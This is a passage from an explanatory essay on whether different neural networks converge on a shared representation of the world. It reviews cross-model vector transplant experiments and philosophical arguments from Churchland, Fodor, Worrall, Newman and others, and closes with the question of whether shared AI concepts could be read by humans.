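The more flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation, so the result doesn't depend on a map flexible enough to perform the receiving model's computation itself. The result is weaker evidence that the models differ by exactly a rotation. Ridge regression penalizes large weights and so tends to produce vectors that are too short, but it did about as well as the rotation once Cheng and colleagues corrected the length. A linear map between two layers of 4,096 neurons also has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, which are hard to estimate from 5,000 facts. The rotation has about half as many, so it is far from simple in that sense, but it can't stretch any direction relative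 to the others.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the converted vectors on facts that a receiver apparently stores but fails to recall, which they call dark memories. A vector from another model recovered 18% of them. They suggest that recall can fail because the receiver builds a poor key, even though the answer is in its weights. This explanation requires that the sender's vector doesn't already carry the answer, but a vector from the middle layers might well carry it.

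### What chains of rotations add

The result for any one pair of models shows that those two share usable structure. It doesn't show that all 12 share the same structure, for the same reason that pair scores don't. Cheng and colleagues therefore also rotated vectors from model A's space into model B's, and then from B's into model C's. This two-step rotation kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C.

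Going from A to C through B distorts any property that A and C share but B lacks, as in the example where each pair of networks shares a different block. We would expect 99% retention if B contains almost everything needed to transfer these facts between A and C.

In a larger group, if chains from A to C kept everything regardless of which model came in between, everything A and C share would have to be present in every model. The evidence doesn't fully show this. With a median of 99%, many chains could still do worse, and 12 of the 20 pairs that Cheng and colleagues tested directly include the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Still, the chain results are better evidence for a universal component among language models than any number of pairwise similarity scores.

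The shared component may also be small. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 largest principal components of each model, the rotation retained a median of 74% of its accuracy, succeeding on roughly 30% of swaps. Hidden states in models of this size usually have thousands of dimensions. The result therefore suggests that most of the transferable information lies in a small part of each model's space, and that the models' largest components match. The remaining quarter of the accuracy depends on smaller components.

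Cheng and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a shared, lower-dimensional structure. But the 256 components only have to distinguish the subjects of 16 kinds of fact. Covering arithmetic, grammar and tone of voice as well might require many more. The experiment also used only facts that both models already knew, which probably favours well-known facts that appear in every model's training data.

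All 12 models in *Plato's Key* learned to predict text, much of it probably the same text. The Umwelt hypothesis also predicts that such models will share a great deal, so the overlap in training data is the main obstacle to treating the paper as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis in particular.

### Rotations between language models and image classifiers

A November 2026 experiment has less of this overlap. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how changes to a representation affect a network's output. For each word *t* and each layer, they computed the direction that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word:

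*v*ₜ = *J*ᵀ*u*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ is the model's output vector for the word, and *J* describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Adding *v*ₜ for "elephant" to the model's hidden states makes the model more likely to write "elephant". An image classifier has such a direction for each class. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two networks' directions using some words or classes, then tested it on others.

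A test between language models of different families compared the side effects of each change. For example, a push towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In the middle layers, the side effects of a rotated direction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiver's own direction. The best linear map did somewhat better, at 0.85, mostly because it could rescale individual directions. A rotation is therefore a good approximation but not an exact description.

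The next test used 19 image classifiers, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. A direction rotated from a language model into a classifier multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20, and transfers from classifiers to language models worked about as well. The effect was positive both ways in all 437 pairs of models. Shared training examples can't explain this, because the classifiers trained only on labelled photographs and never saw text.

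On a logarithmic scale, the effect was 23% as large as that of the receiver's own direction when the classifier was the receiver, and 20% as large when the language model was. The best linear map reached only 27% and 23%, so restricting the map to a rotation was not the main limit. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related classes, so most of what transferred between modalities was coarse. The intended class rose more than any of its close relatives in 47% of cases, compared with 29% by chance.

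People also chose the 1,000 classes from a dictionary of English nouns. The classifiers never saw the names, but they learned distinctions that English already makes. Vision models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, did not show this kind of agreement. With a linear readout for the classes attached, they scored 0.140 on shared neighbours, lower than the 0.174 scored by versions with randomized layers. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the agreement seems to require training towards a meaningful output. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis well, since the shared part appears where people have imposed the same categories on both networks. However, the test is less suited to networks trained without labels, because they have no output of their own for these classes.

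Murphy and Brostow also prove that a rotation between two networks' directions exists exactly when the kernels of those directions match up to scale. For a perfect rotation, geometric similarity and interchangeability are therefore equivalent. The practical test also shows that the receiver's later layers respond to the shared part, and measures how much of the effect remains when the match is imperfect.

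### Longer tasks

Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, whereas naming a capital takes one lookup and a few words. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) tried to improve small language models on mathematics problems by giving them hidden states from larger ones. The senders had 30 and 122 billion parameters and the receivers had 4 billion, and all came from the Qwen family.

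Of the training methods the paper compared, only reinforcement learning, which rewards the receiver for correct solutions, consistently improved on the receiver alone by a large margin. The paper suggests that a small model has trouble imitating a large one's outputs but can learn to use its hidden states as a tool. This result is weaker evidence of a shared representation than *Plato's Key* provides, because a map trained by reward can learn any conversion that helps, much as a stitch can learn to turn red into 0. A more direct test would fit a rotation without using the receiver's answers, then use it to replace hidden states throughout a solution to a new problem.

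## From shared structure to a shared object: the philosophical arguments

When one language model uses another's vector for France to answer "Paris", the two models share some structure. Saying that both vectors are about France is a further claim, and saying that they match because the world has that structure is a stronger one. Philosophers argued over such inferences well before anyone compared large models.

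### Concepts as positions in a space

In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a position in a space of neural activity. Each neuron in a layer supplies one axis, so the layer's activity at any moment is a point. As a network learns to recognize dogs, the points for individual dogs gather in a region around a typical dog, or prototype. The concept's content depends on where that region lies among the others, such as near the region for wolves and far from the one for jellyfish. Two people have similar concepts if their regions lie in similar places relative to their other regions.

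The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same axes. If an axis stands for size in one brain and for ferocity in another, the same position means different things. To match the axes, we have to know which ones represent the same property. That requires a standard for sameness of content, which similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

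Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, added that similarity could not replace sameness even if we could measure it. Being comatose is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. Similarity is also not transitive. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat is not like an explosion. Small differences can also matter a great deal. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without.

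Their general point is that things are always similar in some respect, and we have to say which. Huh and colleagues do not offer a theory of meaning, so they need not explain what makes "Nixon is dead" true. But the general point still applies to them, because each similarity measure compares representations in a different respect.

### What the comparison of geometries established

Churchland replied in 1998 that we can compare two spaces with different axes, or even different numbers of axes, by comparing the distances between prototypes in one with the distances between the corresponding prototypes in the other. He drew on Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They trained small networks on the same classification task, but varied the input encoding and the number of hidden neurons. The distances in the hidden layers were similar across networks.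 Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller account in 2000. Their method is essentially representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists adopted under that name in 2008.

The reply answers the objection about axes, because two networks can have measurably similar geometry even if no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. Fodor and Lepore nevertheless dismissed the reply as beside the point, and it does leave their question about content open. To compare distances, Laakso and Cottrell had to match the states of one network with those of the other. They paired states that the same input had produced, so the match came from outside the networks.

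Matching by geometry alone can even produce the wrong pairing, as it did for the wolf and the cat in the example with four photographs and captions. Such errors should become rarer in larger collections, because each item has more relations that set it apart. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Roads and Love in which the correct matching of concepts across text, images and audio stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew. But a correct match shows only that two states play corresponding roles, not what either state is about.

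Finding similar geometry in some networks also does not show that others share it. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to small face-recognition networks with varied settings and found that the relations between categories of faces can differ between networks. Some of these relations may be by-products of the networks rather than concepts people would recognize.

### Why agreement might point to a common object

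In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, drawn from more than ten phenomena, including the jittering of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The estimates roughly agreed. This would have been an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules, and many scientists who had doubted that molecules exist changed their minds.

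Philosophers call the general form of this reasoning the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Convergent realism adds that successive theories get closer to the truth. Huh and colleagues themselves connect the Platonic hypothesis with this view, as Landau and Keren point out. Neural networks succeed on inputs they have never seen, and networks with different designs and training data represent those inputs similarly. A world with a definite structure that all of them detect would explain both facts.

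Culcu (2025) writes in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect convergence across architectures. But we cannot infer from convergence that networks have discovered real patterns without ruling out other causes. Convergence is weaker evidence for a common object the more likely it would be without one.

### Successful theories that turned out to be false

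The philosopher Larry Laudan argued against convergent realism in 1981 by listing theories that had been successful even though their central terms referred to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Nineteenth-century physicists explained light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, and used the theory to make accurate new predictions. They also agreed about the ether, so agreement was no more reliable than success as a sign that a theory described something real.

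The network that classified photographs by a single pixel also succeeded for the wrong reason. A realist can reply that its success was shallow and that large models succeed on far more varied material. Realists replied similarly to Laudan, limiting their claim to mature theories and to the parts of a theory that produced its successes. This version of realism is easier to test on networks than on the history of science, because researchers can remove a component from a network and see whether the network still succeeds, while historians can only argue about which parts of the ether theory produced its successes.

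In 1980 Bas van Fraassen, another critic of realism, explained success differently. He argued that current theories succeed because scientists discard the ones that fail, just as living mice run from cats because the mice that didn't run died out. This explanation fits neural networks even better, since training changes a network until it succeeds and developers don't release the ones that fail. But selection doesn't explain why what the networks learned also works on new inputs, or why networks that different companies selected separately should resemble each other. The resemblance must come from something the networks have in common, though it need not be the world.

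### Whether the models are independent witnesses

Perrin's estimates were persuasive because their errors were largely independent. Suppose there are ten equally useful ways to organize a set of inputs. If three networks each arrive at one independently, the chance that they all agree is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. If a common object would guarantee that they agree, their agreement favours a common object by 100 to 1.

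Now suppose that the networks' shared training material would, with probability 0.9, lead them all to the same organization even without a common object. They would then agree about 90% of the time anyway, so their agreement could never favour a common object by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, however many networks are added. Each additional independent network, by contrast, would multiply the odds by ten. A survey of 400 pairs of models is therefore little better as evidence for a common object than a survey of 20 if all the models learned from much the same material.

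People produced both the images and the text, so the two are less independent than they may seem. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths we can see (about 380 to 780 nanometres), that people usually hold cameras at eye level, and that image compression discards details we tend not to notice. Audio engineers likewise chose recording rates to suit the human ear. A bird or a deep-sea animal would have collected different data. Bosch and colleagues add that studies of universality rely mostly on two kinds of architecture and on image collections, such as ImageNet, that reflect what photographers like to photograph. They recommend testing networks trained on smells or echolocation, or built to work under the brain's limits on energy and wiring.

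Training methods are a third possible cause of agreement. Ramidi and Scharp warn that common objectives may impose a uniform shape on representations, for example by spreading all the vectors evenly over a sphere. They compare this to storing different kinds of files in one compressed format. But shuffling the captions removes most of the agreement between neighbour lists while leaving each model's geometry intact, so a uniform shape can't be the whole explanation. The models' representations of particular items must also agree.

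Shared human data is harder to rule out as an explanation, but the world may also be a cause. A photograph shows a dog on a beach partly because a dog was there. The question is how much of the shared structure comes from the dog and how much from the habits of people who photograph and describe dogs. Ramidi and Scharp's review includes a comparison in which one side depends less on people. Ritesh Kumar and colleagues predicted how people describe smells, such as "citrus" or "woody", from the molecules' chemical properties alone. The predictions scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the descriptions depend on something in the molecules, but not that a system without a human nose would group smells as we do.

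### Keeping the structure and giving up the objects

Structural realism is a compromise between the no-miracles argument and Laudan's list. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall pointed out that something had survived the end of the ether. Augustin Fresnel, who believed in the ether, had worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light polarized at right angles to the plane in which it travels, the reflected fraction is

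*R* = sin²(*i* − *r*) / sin²(*i* + *r*)

where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. At 45 degrees, ordinary glass reflects about 9% of such light. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light is an electromagnetic wave, gives the same formula. Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about how these quantities relate, and Worrall argued that we should believe what successful theories tell us about relations.

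Structural realism suits the evidence from neural networks because similarity measures compare only relations. A structural realist could say that a shared kernel captures how things in the world relate, without claiming that any neuron or direction stands for a particular thing. But Worrall's argument requires the structure to survive changes of theory. For networks, the equivalent would be a kernel that stays the same when architectures, objectives and data change. The surveys found this stability more in lists of neighbours than in distances.

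Few machine-learning researchers may think of their work in structural realist terms. Culcu classified five papers by their implicit philosophy and found that none were structural realist and three treated representations as human constructions. However, one person did all the classifying and the sample did not include the Platonic paper, so the result is weak evidence about the field.

### Newman's objection

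The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for structural realism in 1928, long before Worrall revived the view. Bertrand Russell had claimed that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if we say only that some relation with a given structure exists, we have said almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has such a relation.

Four coins are enough to show this. Call one of them the dog's coin, another the wolf's, and so on. Define the "kinship" of two coins as the number that the vision model's kernel assigns to their animals, so that the dog's and the wolf's coins have a kinship of 0.94. The coins now have exactly the structure of the vision model's kernel. In general, for any kernel *K* on *n* inputs and any *n* objects, we can pair input *i* with object *b*(*i*) and define

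*K*′(*b*(*i*), *b*(*j*)) = *K*(*i*, *j*)

The match is perfect and tells us nothing about the objects except that there are at least *n* of them. Russell conceded the point.

Alignment scores between two networks escape this objection. Researchers fix the pairing in advance, since each caption belongs to one photograph, and they use the same relation, such as the inner product, for every network, so two networks can fail to agree. The objection applies to the further claim that when two kernels match each other, both also match the structure of the world. That claim is empty until someone specifies which relation between things in the world the kernels are supposed to match.

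Huh and colleagues name a specific relation, which is how often events occur together compared with chance. Their claim could be false, so it answers Newman's objection. But how often events occur together depends on which events are counted. Dogs and leashes, for example, would appear together more often in city photographs than in farm photographs, and nothing in the mathematics determines which collection represents the world itself.

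### Relations that a network learned and uses

Newman saw that a structural realist could respond by counting only important relations and ignoring contrived ones like the kinship of coins. But it was hard to say what makes a relation important without claiming to know more than structure. For neural networks, we can use a practical criterion and count a relation only if training produced it, it holds for new inputs, and the network does worse without it.

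This criterion rules out empty matches such as the one among the coins. We can infer nothing about a fifth coin from how the first four are related, whereas a network that has learned to group dogs with wolves can also place a photograph of a coyote that was not in its training data. If a relation keeps working on new cases that nobody used to define it, it must depend on some regularity in whatever produced those cases.

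Grouping dogs with wolves suits the vision model's task and grouping them with cats suits the language model's, so both relations are learned, useful and real. We could choose between them only by choosing a task, but the Platonic hypothesis needs a single target that doesn't depend on the task. The hypothesis would have to add that one structure is best for all tasks together, or that a large enough network keeps all the useful relations at once.

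Ramidi and Scharp illustrate a related problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. This definition of "grue" relies on "green" and "blue", but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a complicated definition of "green". Every existing photograph fits both vocabularies, so a kernel computed from those photographs gives no reason to choose one over the other. Huh and colleagues would appeal to networks' tendency to find simple solutions. Green is simpler for a network that receives colours as numbers, but people chose that encoding.

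### Accepting the structure and rejecting the Platonic conclusion

Ramidi and Scharp distinguish several theses that they think Huh and colleagues conflate. They accept that representations from different languages and modalities share an invariant structure. They take no position on whether this sharing is increasing, or on whether the shared structure is accurate or becoming more accurate. They reject the claim that the structure represents reality at its most fundamental level.

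Their main counterexample is the dragon. The English word and its Portuguese counterpart have similar neighbours, such as "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The structure is shared even though dragons do not exist. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how we experience the world. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both into the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Still others, such as "if" and "the", do not seem to describe anything.

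Even a statement about the physical world can depend on how we choose to measure it. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 41 to 50, does not. Distances in a representation also depend on how we scale it. The rectangle of animals and its squeezed copy contain the same facts but have different ratios of distances, so we would need a reason to treat one set of ratios, rather than the other, as a feature of the animals.

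These examples count against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues don't need to make that claim. They speak of a "statistical model of reality", and stories and pictures of dragons are real things with real statistics. The examples are a stronger objection to the step that extends the result from one modality to another, because that step treats every photograph and sentence as an observation of an event, and a sentence about a dragon is not one.

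Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by how people make representations. Things that occur together in our experience, such as mountains and trails, also occur together in what we write and photograph, and networks learn these patterns. If one person photographs a dog and another describes it, the image and the text both come from the dog and the two people's attention to it. The explanation also covers imaginary things, because they belong to the same system of human representations. It accounts for the agreement between networks without assuming a privileged description of the world. It also predicts less agreement for data that hasn't been filtered through human experience, a prediction that existing surveys have hardly tested.

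But Ramidi and Scharp are probably too quick to accept an invariant structure. Some of the studies they review found very weak similarity. In one, the similarities between words in the language model ELMo had an average correlation of only about 0.086 with the similarities between people's brain responses to those words. That may be above chance, but it is far too low to show a common geometry.

### A snapshot of human practice

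*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the convergence and the mathematics that Huh and colleagues present but rejects their interpretation. Kernels contain only relations, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic of the process that generates the data. Their derivation does not require an ideal object behind that statistic. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, which argued that the things we call "games" have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances like those within a family. On this reading, categories are useful ways to compress experience. Images and text correspond because human practice, within physical limits, connects them, and the shared geometry reflects that changing practice at one point in time.

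Researchers could test this. If the geometry reflects practice, a network trained on text from 1850 should differ systematically from one trained on today's text wherever habits have changed, even if the things themselves have not. For instance, "dog" might lie closer to "sheep" and "hunt" in the first network, and closer to "sofa" in the second. Relations that physical limits impose, such as those between fire, heat and smoke, should hardly change. A realist would expect both results too, and could treat the stable part as the common target. The two sides would then disagree about how large the stable part is.

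### What makes a representation about something

Landau and Keren argue that even if two networks had identical kernels for every photograph ever taken, we would still not know what their representations are about. Their argument starts from what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose that a state occurs whenever a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state's causes fit the meaning "dog, or horse in bad light" as well as they fit "dog", so we can't conclude from them that the network is mistaken about the horse, as we would like to. The state also goes along with the pattern of light that reaches the camera, so it might be about that pattern.

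A similarity score cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If two networks both mistake badly lit horses for dogs, their kernels agree about those horses too, and the shared mistake raises the score. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues' work on chance similarity as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. But chance similarity shrinks as researchers add inputs, while the disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited inputs and perfect measurement.

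One family of answers ties content to function. A state means "dog" if its function is to help the system respond to dogs, and it is in error when a horse triggers it. Older versions derive this function from evolution, but networks have no evolutionary history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows a state to acquire its function through learning and feedback, and he gives weight to how other parts of the system use the state. Landau and Keren therefore recommend that researchers find out which parts of a network carry content and what later layers do with them.

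The transplant experiments show that two models' vectors for France can serve the same function, which is better evidence of shared content than a similarity score. But the experiments concern only the retrieval of one word after another, and philosophers disagree about whether a system that has learned only from text can refer to the country itself.

### Maps for action

Bosch and colleagues recommend pragmatism, which judges a model of the world by how useful it is rather than how accurately it represents reality. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what actions it can take, and a simulation of every particle would not help. Different models can be equally good if they serve different purposes. A bat's model and a bee's model should agree where the animals' ways of life overlap, and neither is more correct where the models differ.

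They argue for pragmatism mainly on the grounds that it suits neuroscience, where researchers want to know how environments, goals and brains shape representations. This supports adopting pragmatism as a working method, but it isn't evidence that the world lacks a single structure, and they do not claim to settle that debate.

Pragmatism and realism are also easier to combine than the contrast suggests. A subway map and a street map serve different purposes, and each is accurate about some features of the same city. Bosch and colleagues explain the agreement between language and vision models by saying that both have to represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well. A realist would accept that this structure exists. The two sides disagree about whether better models of every kind would end up with the same representation, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. A realist can reject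 that hypothesis, because the world may have a definite structure that no single learner ever captures as a whole.

### Whether humans could read the shared concepts

Some researchers hope that convergence would make AI systems' concepts readable by humans. If every capable learner finds the same structure, and people have found it too, then an AI system's concepts should correspond to ours. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, a prominent version of this idea, the physical world has compact summaries that a wide range of learners will discover, and human concepts are largely such summaries.

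The temperature of a gas is the standard example. We can estimate it from any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, measuring one part gives us almost no further information about a distant part. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved that, under certain conditions, learners that make the same predictions can translate such summaries into each other's terms. The theorem does not show that most concepts an AI system relies on are like temperature.

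Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the concepts a machine uses into those humans already understand, those people could learn with effort and good explanations, and "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's behaviour but which no human could understand. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in such a system, while the weaker version covers only most of what is important. They think interpretability research depends on at least the weaker version, but they offer no argument that either is true.

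Machines could converge on concepts alien to us, so convergence doesn't supply the missing argument. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in ways that people barely notice, so that a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, for example. They then labelled that picture "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. It had learned from useful patterns that people can't see, and networks of different designs tend to learn many of the same ones.

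The evidence from vision models is more hopeful, but mixed. People could see a theme in nearly all of the most universal dimensions that Hebart's group showed them, so people can already interpret most of what these models share. But the models learned largely from human photographs, many of them with human labels. Someone who understood only the shared dimensions would also miss the less universal ones, which matter just as much to the models' similarities.

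Further convergence could move representations away from human concepts. If similarity rises with capability, as in the Anna Karenina scenario, two systems far more capable than people should resemble each other more than either resembles us. Representations would become easier for people to read only if the common target were close to human concepts, or if better systems kept our concepts and added new ones we could learn.

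Even when a human concept has a close counterpart in an AI system, somebody has to find it. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two islanders without knowing what coconuts are. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the octopus could use a camera to build a space of images, search for a transformation that aligns that space with the islanders' words, and so work out what a coconut looks like. People might interpret an AI system's concepts in the same way. But the method requires humans to have something that corresponds to the system's concept, and with current models it often finds only the right general category.

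A close match can also fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a system's concept of a safe action agrees with ours in every case we check, but also includes a few actions we would consider disastrous. Any average score would still be almost perfect, because those actions are such a small share of the total.
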